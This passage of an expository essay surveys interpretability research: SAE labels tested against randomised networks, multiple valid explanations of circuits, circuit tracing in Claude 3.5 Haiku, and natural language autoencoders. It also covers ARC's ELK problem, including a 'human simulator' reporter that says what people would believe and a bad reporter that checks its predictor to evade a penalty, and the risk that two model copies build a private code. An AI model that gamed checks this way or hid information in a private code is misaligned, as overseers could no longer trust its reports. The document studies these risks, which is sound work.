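A feature that is active only on the token "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random ones. In the random versions of the largest model, features that responded to more tokens usually had labels that scored worse. In the trained version, some features responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels, a difference that the average score did not show. But high entropy alone is not a sign of learning, because the noise control also had high entropy.

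Some labels from the random networks show the explainer adding a meaning. In the untrained version of the largest model, one feature's top examples all contained the word "trainers", which referred to tennis coaches, simulators for practising tasks, and Asics shoes. The label began with people who train others and went on to units of measurement and acronyms. In a fully randomised version, a feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer said the feature represented nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. This resembles the mistake with "coff" and coffee, but is easier to recognise because a randomised network has learned nothing about authority.

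### What a random network passes on

There is an innocent explanation for the high scores. Text already has a sparse structure, since only a few of the many possible words and topics are present at any point. Let *z* be a list of what is present, mostly zeros, and let the columns of a matrix *D* hold a direction for each item. The network's input is then *x* = *Dz*. A layer that multiplies this input by a random matrix *W* produces

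*Wx* = *W*(*Dz*) = (*WD*)*z*

Multiplying by *W* changes the directions from the columns of *D* to those of *WD* but leaves the list *z* unchanged. An SAE that searches for a sparse list may therefore find *z* again, even though *W* is untrained.

Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications, so Heap and colleagues ran experiments on small random networks with such steps. The sparse structure appeared to survive. The random networks may also have added sparse structure, since their outputs were almost as easy to encode sparsely when the input was unstructured noise. The researchers did not determine how much each effect contributes to their main result.

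On this reading, the SAE and the label may both be right. "The word 'small'" can accurately describe a feature in a random network and predict the feature's activity on new text. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it would be a faithful account of what the feature responds to. But it would not show what the network learned in training, which is usually what people want to know. Someone who reads the label "sycophantic praise" is likely to conclude that the model has learned to recognise flattery, when the label might fit only because the text contains flattering words.

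Familiar labels also tend to fit because people wrote the input text, so the structure that a random network passes on consists largely of human words and topics. An explainer that expects such categories will often be right about a random network's features, but this is little evidence that it could recognise an unfamiliar concept that a network learned in training.

A high score for a label can be weak evidence that the feature came from a trained network. Suppose that 90% of features in trained networks and 87% of those in random ones have labels that pass some test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a feature came from a trained network by 0.90/0.87, or about 1.03, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 51%.

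Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, and they don't conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not appear sparsely in the record of a game the way rare words do in text. A random network would then have less sparsity to pass on from its input.

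### Randomising the SAE instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the language models intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline, the features' directions were random and fixed. In another, they started at random and could move only a limited distance during training. In a third, the weights that determine when each feature is active were random and fixed, and training adjusted only the activation threshold and the directions used for reconstruction.

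In the headline results, the baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs on interpretability. They also scored 0.69 to the SAEs' 0.72 on a test of whether single features track known concepts, and 0.73 to 0.72 on a test of editing facts. However, the baselines came this close largely because of the limited-movement baseline. It scored 0.79 on reconstruction, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained SAE and only about 0.6 for the baselines with fixed parts. On editing facts, the baseline with fixed directions scored at most 0.62. With fixed random activation weights, only about 30% of features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

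The limited-movement baseline is also less random than its name, "soft-frozen", suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction *r*. A direction at that limit can be written as

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *u* is any direction at right angles to *r*. In the 2,304-dimensional space of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in size. Training could raise a feature's similarity to some useful direction from about 0.02 to about 0.6, which leaves a great deal of room for learning. The baselines with fixed parts are the stricter comparison, and fully trained SAEs beat them clearly on some measures, though hardly at all on others.

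Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most frequent ones, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well without finding the features that produced it. They present their results as a criticism of the usual tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since used fixed random directions as a baseline outside language.

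A label that describes the model should also hold when the SAE changes but the model doesn't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, varying only the random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but one group of features reappeared in almost none. Removing these unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. The unstable features' labels also mentioned substrings more often (38.9%, compared with 11.3% for stable features).

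Together, the unstable features covered a region of the model's internal space that other SAEs also covered, so they were not just noise. Different SAEs divided this region differently. An accurate label for one of these features may therefore describe one division among several, and another SAE may have no matching feature.

### 101 features called "plural nouns"

A label may also fail to distinguish its feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Jordan McCann examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier project. Counting labels as the same only if their wording was identical, he found 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features across 18 layers and four kinds of component.

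McCann measured how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. Picking one of 722 features at random involves log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits, of uncertainty. If *nₐ* features share label *a* and there are *N* features in total, the average uncertainty that remains after reading the label is

Σ (*nₐ*/*N*) log₂ *nₐ*

where the sum runs over all the different labels. This came to 2.85 bits, so the labels supplied 6.65 of the 9.5 bits, or 70%. The remaining uncertainty is equivalent to choosing between about seven equally likely features. For a feature labelled "plural nouns", it is a choice between 101.

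All 101 labels could be accurate. According to the experts' notes, some of these features are active in algebra, others in scientific text or several languages, and some predict words such as "are" and "were". A detection test checks whether "plural nouns" predicts one feature's activity, but not whether it would predict another's equally well. Two features that have the same label and are active on the same test passages must get the same score. A claim that the model uses its "plural nouns" feature to choose a verb could therefore refer to any of the 101 features, and an intervention on the wrong one might have no effect.

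The exact percentages probably don't apply to SAE features in general. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels concern singular or plural forms, so the collection leans heavily towards one area of grammar, which makes repeated labels more likely. But counting only identical wording misses near-duplicates such as "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases). McCann expects automatic labels to repeat at least as often, but he did not measure them.

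When Li and colleagues used their trained explainer to label a feature, they included the feature's layer in the input. Leaving the layer out or giving the wrong one changed the labels little, and about three quarters of the tokens in the new labels matched the originals. The labels evidently contained little that was specific to a layer, which may be because the layers represent similar things in similar ways, as Li and colleagues suggest.

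A shared label can be informative, because a model may represent the same concept in several layers. McCann proposes dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share it, but this would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101 even if all 101 features did the same thing. McCann also proposes comparing a feature with others that are active on similar text, which is fairer because it tests whether the label misses a real difference between them.

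### Penalising a reporter that works with any predictor

ARC had proposed a similar idea for reporters, a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter works with. A reporter "works" with a predictor, roughly, if its answers look plausible to a person. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. Christiano and colleagues write that it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal to find out whether there is a diamond in the room. If the predictor stored its information differently, the same check would produce gibberish. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way.

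Nobody can count all possible predictors, so ARC's algorithm searches for a simpler one that would satisfy the same reporter. Let *P* be the real predictor and *R* the reporter. For any predictor *Q*, let *L*(*Q*) be the implausibility of *R*'s answers when it is attached to *Q*, plus a measure of *Q*'s complexity. Starting from *P*, the algorithm looks for the alternative *Q*\* with the lowest *L*. The penalty is

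*L*(*P*) − *L*(*Q*\*) + complexity of *R*

With a human simulator, *Q*\* may be a much simpler predictor, so *L*(*Q*\*) is low and the penalty is high. The first two terms nearly cancel with a direct translator, because *Q*\* has to keep most of the structure that the translator uses. Christiano and colleagues note that the plausibility check must be demanding, because otherwise a predictor that is certain nothing interesting ever happens would pass it with almost any reporter.

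Neither ARC nor the studies of random networks compare this penalty with randomisation tests, but the penalty and the tests both replace the system that an explanation is supposed to describe, and treat the explanation as suspect if it still works. A labeller who relies on regularities in the text resembles the human simulator, because those regularities remain when the network changes.

ARC keeps the reporter fixed and changes the predictor, whereas Heap and colleagues trained new SAEs and wrote new labels for each network, so they tested the labelling process rather than individual labels. A closer equivalent to ARC's approach would take a label written for a trained network and check whether it fits some feature in a random one equally well.

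### A reporter that checks which predictor it has

ARC also found a way to defeat its own penalty. A bad reporter could store a description of its predictor and check for a match before answering. If the predictor matched, the reporter would answer exactly as a human simulator does, and otherwise it would output nonsense. It would then work with only one predictor and so avoid the penalty, but its answers would still be what people would have believed anyway.

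Memorising the predictor makes the reporter more complex, which increases its penalty. This is enough to rule out the bad reporter when the predictor takes a lot of information to describe. But a predictor that simulates atoms might take little, because it could consist of a few physical laws applied to an enormous number of particles.

ARC uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three short rules, to illustrate the problem. The predictor needs only the rules and the likely starting positions. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object people recognise, and these patterns could be very large. A human simulator combined with a memorised copy of the rules could then be simpler than the direct translator, in which case the penalty would favour it. ARC still thought the approach promising where the predictor is much more complex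 than the reporter, which it considered the typical case.

The same loophole exists for labels. Suppose an explainer writes "coffee" for the "coff" feature of a trained network, but writes vague labels when a random network's examples look incoherent. Its scores would fall sharply on random networks, so it would pass a randomisation test even though "coffee" is wrong. This could happen without any intent to deceive. Even the noise control of Heap and colleagues would give the same result, since almost any label does badly when the same word looks different every time. Passing a randomisation test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for claiming that a label reflects what a network learned.

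*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise calls passing such a test "a low bar". The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper suggests other comparisons, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained version, which could show where in the network, or when in training, a feature began to fit its label. However, ARC's bad reporter would also produce nonsense after these changes, so catching a wrong label that depends on the network still requires inputs like the sentence about a coffin.

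## Choosing the mechanism that looks sensible

A label describes a single feature. To explain how a model reaches an answer, researchers have to combine many features into a mechanism, an account of the steps in the computation and where in the network each one happens. Mistakes in the labels carry over into this account, which can also be wrong about how the features work together.

### How a mechanism takes shape

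In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training text.

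The researchers built a large graph of how features influenced each other and the answer, then removed the parts that contributed little. They labelled the remaining features by looking at the text that activates them, and grouped features with related meanings by hand, under names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In the finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together lead to "Austin". The researchers concluded that the model does take these two steps, but also uses a shortcut.

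People's preferences can affect the result at every stage. Researchers may choose behaviours they can already imagine an explanation for. They group features by what they think belongs together. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as subjective simplifications, and they mostly left out what they call "boring" circuits, such as features that are active when a prompt is about numbers. These features are necessary, but they don't explain how the model computes a particular answer.

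Without a fixed rule for when to stop studying a graph, researchers are also likely to stop once the picture makes sense to them. According to the paper, a trained person can find the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within an hour or two. Researchers then choose which results to publish. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successes, which the researchers call "undoubtedly a biased sample".

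As a precaution, the researchers settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, which kept them from adjusting either to fit the results. They also report being surprised, although they did not register their predictions in advance. They expected the model to improvise a rhyming couplet and pick a rhyme only at the end of the second line, but features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before that line began. So the method can overturn a first guess. But people also plan rhymes ahead, so the new explanation was still a familiar one.

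### Tens of thousands of accounts of one small network

A sensible-looking mechanism would be less of a worry if the usual tests ruled out every alternative. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether they do. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets researchers' standards. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check all, or nearly all, possible explanations.

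Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs *A* and *B* is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "only *A*" and "only *B*" separately and output 1 if either is true.

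| *A* | *B* | At least one | Not both | Only *A* | Only *B* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give the right output for every input, so only the network's internal activity could show which one it uses.

Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies that interpretability researchers follow. One starts by finding a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interprets the neurons in it. The team tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR without error.

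They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps. A reading is consistent if running the network and then reading a neuron always gives the same result as reading the earlier neurons and then applying the logical step. Suppose a neuron's activity equals *A* + *B*, so it is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows of the table. Someone could read it as "at least one" by counting 1 and 2 as true, or as "both" by counting only 2 as true. Either reading can be consistent if the later neurons have readings that fit it. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

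The other strategy starts with an algorithm, looks for neurons that could carry out its steps, and tests them by changing their activity. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain neurons represent "at least one". When both inputs are 0, this step has the value 0 and the network outputs 0. The researcher then replaces those neurons' activity with the activity they have when only *B* is 1. If the account is right, "at least one" becomes 1, "not both" is still 1, and the output should change to 1. An account gets a perfect score if every such replacement has the predicted effect. The researchers tested only the two algorithms in the table, and both got perfect scores. Together, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

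As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first numbers are underestimates, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to save computation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

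Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of competing explanations, at least up to four functions. This suggests that networks trained on more tasks have fewer competing explanations. Language models perform far more tasks than these networks, but they are also far larger, so the same may not be true of them.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. The more recent *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence that it persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Different circuits need not be different mechanisms, since a model may carry out the same computation in several places. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites research that found this, but the circuits it reports were not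 functionally interchangeable.

### What breaks the tie

When competing explanations pass all the same tests, like two labels that fit the same passages equally well, a researcher who wants a single answer has to choose between them on other grounds.

In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither sparsity nor simplicity, an obvious criterion, singled out one explanation. They also doubt that an entirely different explanation should be dismissed because it involves one more neuron. They cite psychological research suggesting that people want a definite conclusion and prefer explanations that unite scattered observations in one coherent story. These preferences could make people overlook a tie between explanations.

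The order in which researchers test hypotheses can determine which explanation they accept, without anyone noticing. There are 56 ways to write XOR using "and", "or" and "not" in at most three layers. Someone studying the XOR network might start with "one or the other, but not both", because that is how people say it in English. That hypothesis would get a perfect score, and the search would probably end there. A colleague who started with "only *A* or only *B*" would also get a perfect score, and would be just as confident in a different explanation. In larger models, researchers have no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test, and in earlier work they proposed a few by hand.

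A tie between explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it with classical mechanics, where two formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. A tie matters more when people want to learn from a model's reasoning, as with microscope AI, or to find out whether a model reached a safe answer for a reason that will hold in other situations.

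### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Researchers can check how misleading a sensible account is by studying a machine that engineers already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip in the Atari games console of the late 1970s. They knew how all its 3,510 transistors were connected and could record or disable any of them.

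They used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the "behaviours". They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped either one game or two. The usual logic of such experiments would suggest that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

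Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that only some games happen to need during start-up. The experiment produced an explanation in terms of games because the researchers had chosen games as the behaviours to study.

Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. The five examples in the paper had no direct role in setting brightness, though a neuroscientist might have described such transistors as brightness detectors.

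One statistical method correctly indicated that the chip's registers, which store small amounts of data, influence its accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip was running Pitfall. Another method identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. None of the methods produced the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, performs an operation and stores the result.

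Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from chips to brains, and the same caution applies to generalising from chips to neural networks. Disabling transistors might also have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a game. But they could recognise the Donkey Kong transistor as a mistake only because they already knew how the chip worked, and nobody has a circuit diagram of a language model to check explanations against.

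### Would the right answer click into place?

ARC considered what would happen if a predictor's model of the world contained nothing that obviously corresponded to a diamond or a robber. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe giving us the simulation's code and a program that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the rules through ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years. If people could study the code, they might take a few years to work out which parts corresponded to everyday objects. Once they found the true correspondence, it might be obviously right, and their understanding might "click into place".

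If people could reliably recognise the right correspondence, designers could perhaps use that ability to train a reporter. But ARC wanted a description of how people would recognise it for any predictor they might receive, not just the hope that they could. Nobody would need to carry out the procedure in practice, but ARC wanted to be convinced that a team with enough time could. Without such a description, ARC thought the search might still find a human simulator.

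The fact that an explanation makes sense can be evidence that it is correct. Someone who decodes a long secret message into fluent English can be confident of having found the right key, because a wrong key would almost certainly produce nonsense. If the message had only four letters, many keys would turn it into a word, yet the feeling of having solved it might be the same. How strongly that feeling supports an answer depends on how many wrong answers would also have produced it, and the XOR network shows that this number can be very large.

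Christiano and colleagues had a similar concern about checking a reporter's answers for consistency. They suspect there is always some way to pass the checks without translating the predictor's knowledge. Otherwise, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people also seem to need other preferences, such as one for simple models that have worked before, to choose between consistent stories. Passing the checks depends mostly on knowing how people think, which could be easier than translating the knowledge of a sufficiently complicated predictor. They call this argument "very far from watertight", and think some check might still favour honest translation.

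### Explanatory optimism

A perfect method for recognising the right account would be useless if people couldn't understand that account. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) gave the name "principle of explanatory optimism" to the assumption that people can. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems. The weak form holds that humans can understand most of these systems' important behaviour. The class consists of systems whose explanatory knowledge falls within some level of complexity, and the paper leaves that level for others to define.

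Explanatory optimism allows that a model may use concepts that people do not understand. People could learn some of these concepts, given time, good explanations and suitable tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for those that affect the model's computation but that people could never understand. Explanatory optimism requires alien concepts to be few or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that this is true, and call on other researchers to make the principle precise and then prove or refute it.

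Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that if the weak form is false, mechanistic interpretability will meet obstacles it can't overcome. In that case, they think researchers should consider working on something else. People might also have to live in a world built on knowledge that only machines have.

The failure might not be obvious, however. Researchers would still look for accounts that made sense to them, and would find some that passed the available tests. They would probably set aside the cases they couldn't understand, so the published record could look much the same whether or not the principle was true. Lindsey and colleagues gained insight into about a quarter of their prompts, but that doesn't show whether the principle is true, because the other cases might reflect alien concepts or just imperfect tools.

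Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations depend on the people who produce them. They point out that anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and correspond to directions. But they also argue that a network contains a real mechanism for an explanation to match. By their standard, an explanation is faithful only if it matches the model's internal activity step by step, even if it produces the same outputs.

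A well-known argument from the philosophy of science has been adapted to support the claim that people can recognise an explanation that is close to the real mechanism. The original argument is that it would be a miracle for a scientific theory to make many accurate new predictions without being at least roughly true. Likewise, if an explanation predicts a network's activity at each layer, and the activity responds to interventions as a representation should, the explanation is probably close to the real mechanism.

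The XOR results weaken this argument, because thousands of incompatible accounts succeeded there without any miracle. But those accounts had to match only a few simple steps on a handful of inputs. It would be much harder to predict detailed activity throughout a large model by luck. The argument is most convincing when an account predicts something specific that its rivals do not.

### Swapping Texas for California

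Lindsey and colleagues ran a test of this kind. If the model reaches "Austin" by way of Texas, then replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. They reran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified a group of California features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

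The swap is much better evidence than a good score for a label. It counts against the idea that the model only recalls "Austin" as a memorised response to "Dallas", because then there would be no intermediate step at which to swap one state for another. The intervention is also unlikely to have just disrupted the model. If disruption had led the model to name one of the 50 state capitals at random, it would have chosen Sacramento only 2% of the time. The experiments on the chip could show only that a game needed a certain transistor, whereas the swap made the model correctly name the capital of a state that the prompt hadn't asked about.

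Other interventions were consistent with the diagram. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model's next word was not a capital. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states also worked, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly, perhaps because such places fit less well into a mechanism for states.

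The result doesn't establish what the "California" features represent. They might stand for the state in general, its government, or whatever the model associates with Sacramento, and all three interpretations predict the answer "Sacramento". A narrower meaning is plausible because one of the Texas features is active on text about law and government in Texas. Making the same swap in a prompt about a state's largest city would help distinguish the interpretations, since a general California feature should lead to "Los Angeles" and a feature tied to Sacramento should not.

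### Features from a substitute model

The features in the diagram belong to a cross-layer transcoder, not to Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. The transcoder is a second network with 30 million sparse features, which Anthropic's researchers trained to imitate some of the model's internal processing. A transcoder imitates what a part of the model does to its input, whereas an SAE rebuilds the model's activity at one point. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls the combined system a "replacement model".

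The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers correct it on each prompt with error terms that they can't interpret. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and treat them as fixed. The diagram therefore doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

The researchers made the swap in the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it answered "Sacramento". The arrows in the diagram are less certain than this result. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their procedure holds activity at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer must agree with the diagram. Effects after that layer could contradict the diagram, and some of the indirect connections it shows may not exist in the original model, so they consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

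Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting a list, which many algorithms can do with the same result. A substitute that reproduces a model's behaviour may likewise use a different method from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network whose workings were known. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced computations with several successive steps with sums of single steps. It could do this because a feature in one layer can contribute directly to all later layers, bypassing the steps in between.

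This fault removes intermediate steps instead of inventing them, so it would not explain the Texas result and, if anything, makes the two-step account more credible. It does cast doubt on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, because part of that shortcut could come from the transcoder. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the view that the method can find interesting structure, but also gives some evidence that different substitutes may divide up a mechanism differently.

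### Different neurons with the same effect

Working with a model's own neurons avoids the substitute but doesn't guarantee a unique account. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three small language models on two-step questions. In one example, the model had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* to answer "Scar". Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activity they had when the model was asked only for the main character. The model then answered "Simba". Across the three models, replacing activity in this way made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activity of random neurons never did.

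With 12 neurons there are only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preferred answer. Two researchers could find different sets of neurons, perform the same experiment and each report success. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, although Yavuz noticed this pattern only after looking at some of the results.

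Part of the effect was also unrelated to Simba. Replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity from an unrelated question typically removed 85% to 92% of the model's preference for the correct answer over the intermediate one. We would expect the change to "Simba" if the neurons carry the main character's identity, but we would also largely expect it if they support the correct answer and any disturbance weakens that support.

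In another experiment, a group of neurons passed the usual checks even though they seemed to carry no relevant information. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, chose between two possible capitals for each of ten countries. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded and new questions. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the activity they had on questions about other countries, the model's preference barely changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the model relied on. There was no sign that they stored anything about any capital, although the zeroing results alone would naturally have suggested that they helped the model to recall capitals.

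## Translating activations directly into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turns an activation, meaning a model's entire internal activity at one token, into a few paragraphs of English. Unlike an SAE, it doesn't produce numbered directions that somebody has to name, so nobody collects top-activating examples, chooses between labels or groups features into a diagram. If human expectations entered only at those steps, an NLA's descriptions should be free of them.

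Trained explainers of SAE features also write descriptions without reading examples, but they learn from existing labels. The main stage of an NLA's training uses no labels and instead rewards a description for how well a second model can recover the activation from it.

### The verbaliser and the reconstructor

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the numbers for one token would normally go, and writes a description. The other copy, the reconstructor, computes a new list of numbers from the description alone. It contains only the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation, which was about two thirds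 of the way through the model in the main experiments.

Let *z* be the original activation, *t* the text and *ẑ* the activation that the reconstructor computes from *t*. Training tries to reduce the average of ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖², the same reconstruction error as in an SAE. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖²) / (average of ‖*z* − *z̄*‖²)

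Here *z̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output *z̄*, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always outputting *z̄* gave an average error of 0.5 and reconstructing from the text gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

The reconstructor can learn from correct answers, because its output should match the original activation. Nobody has correct descriptions for the verbaliser to learn from, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions, receives a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller, and becomes more likely to write descriptions like those that earned high rewards.

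### Where the readable English comes from

The reconstruction error doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added two constraints to keep the text in plain English, and both introduce expectations.

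The first addition is a preparatory stage called the warm start. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises each text up to the cut. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

Claude is given the text but not the activation, and is asked for the four or five features that would matter most to a language model predicting the next words. One passage described arrests at the Korean court in 1519 and broke off in the middle of "Joseon", the name of the dynasty. Claude pointed out the formal style of a historical chronicle, the sequence of political events and the need to finish the name. An attentive person given the same instructions could have written something similar. The verbaliser is therefore first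 trained to describe activations using a reader's guesses about what a model would represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this stage introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

The second addition is a penalty for moving away from the warm-start style. In simplified form, the verbaliser's training tries to maximise the average of

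−‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² − β*K*

where *K* measures how far its choice of words has moved from its choice after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let π₀(*t*) be the probability that the warm-start verbaliser would write the text *t* for this activation. For a fixed reconstructor, the best possible verbaliser writes *t* with probability

π(*t*) ∝ π₀(*t*) × exp(−‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² / β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for an explainer choosing a label. The warm-start verbaliser supplies the prior, and the reconstruction supplies the fit. If two descriptions lead to equally good reconstructions, the odds between them are the same as they were after the warm start. With a β of 0.01, a description that was initially 100 times less probable than its rival would need a reconstruction error about 0.046 lower to become equally probable. Real training only approximates this optimum, and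 the reconstructor changes as well, but the formula shows why an expected description has an advantage even though nobody chooses it.

### How far training moves from the summaries

The FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. An NLA trained only to imitate Claude's summaries therefore recovers roughly half of what a finished NLA does, and later training adds the rest.

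The increase could have several causes. The reconstructor may get better at using the same kind of text, the descriptions may include more details of the input, or the two copies may develop a private code. The descriptions may also begin to report things the model has worked out that a reader of the input would not think of. People who want to learn something new about the model hope for this last cause, but the FVE does not distinguish it from the others.

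A private code seems unlikely to explain much of the reconstruction accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the loss did not grow over training. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an uninvolved model reword the descriptions from one publicly released autoencoder. The resulting loss was only 2.1% of the distance to a description of a different activation.

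More detail about the input could explain much of an NLA's score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They also trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of Qwen's input, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at those 12 positions. The figures for Claude come from other models and are not directly comparable. But because the input tokens alone can produce a score of 0.64, a similar score for an NLA is weak evidence that its descriptions go beyond the input.

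Descriptions can become less useful as reconstruction improves. Across 12 training runs, results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at naming a plausible technique behind a mathematical answer and at indicating when a piece of prose was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may contribute too little to reconstruction for training to preserve it.

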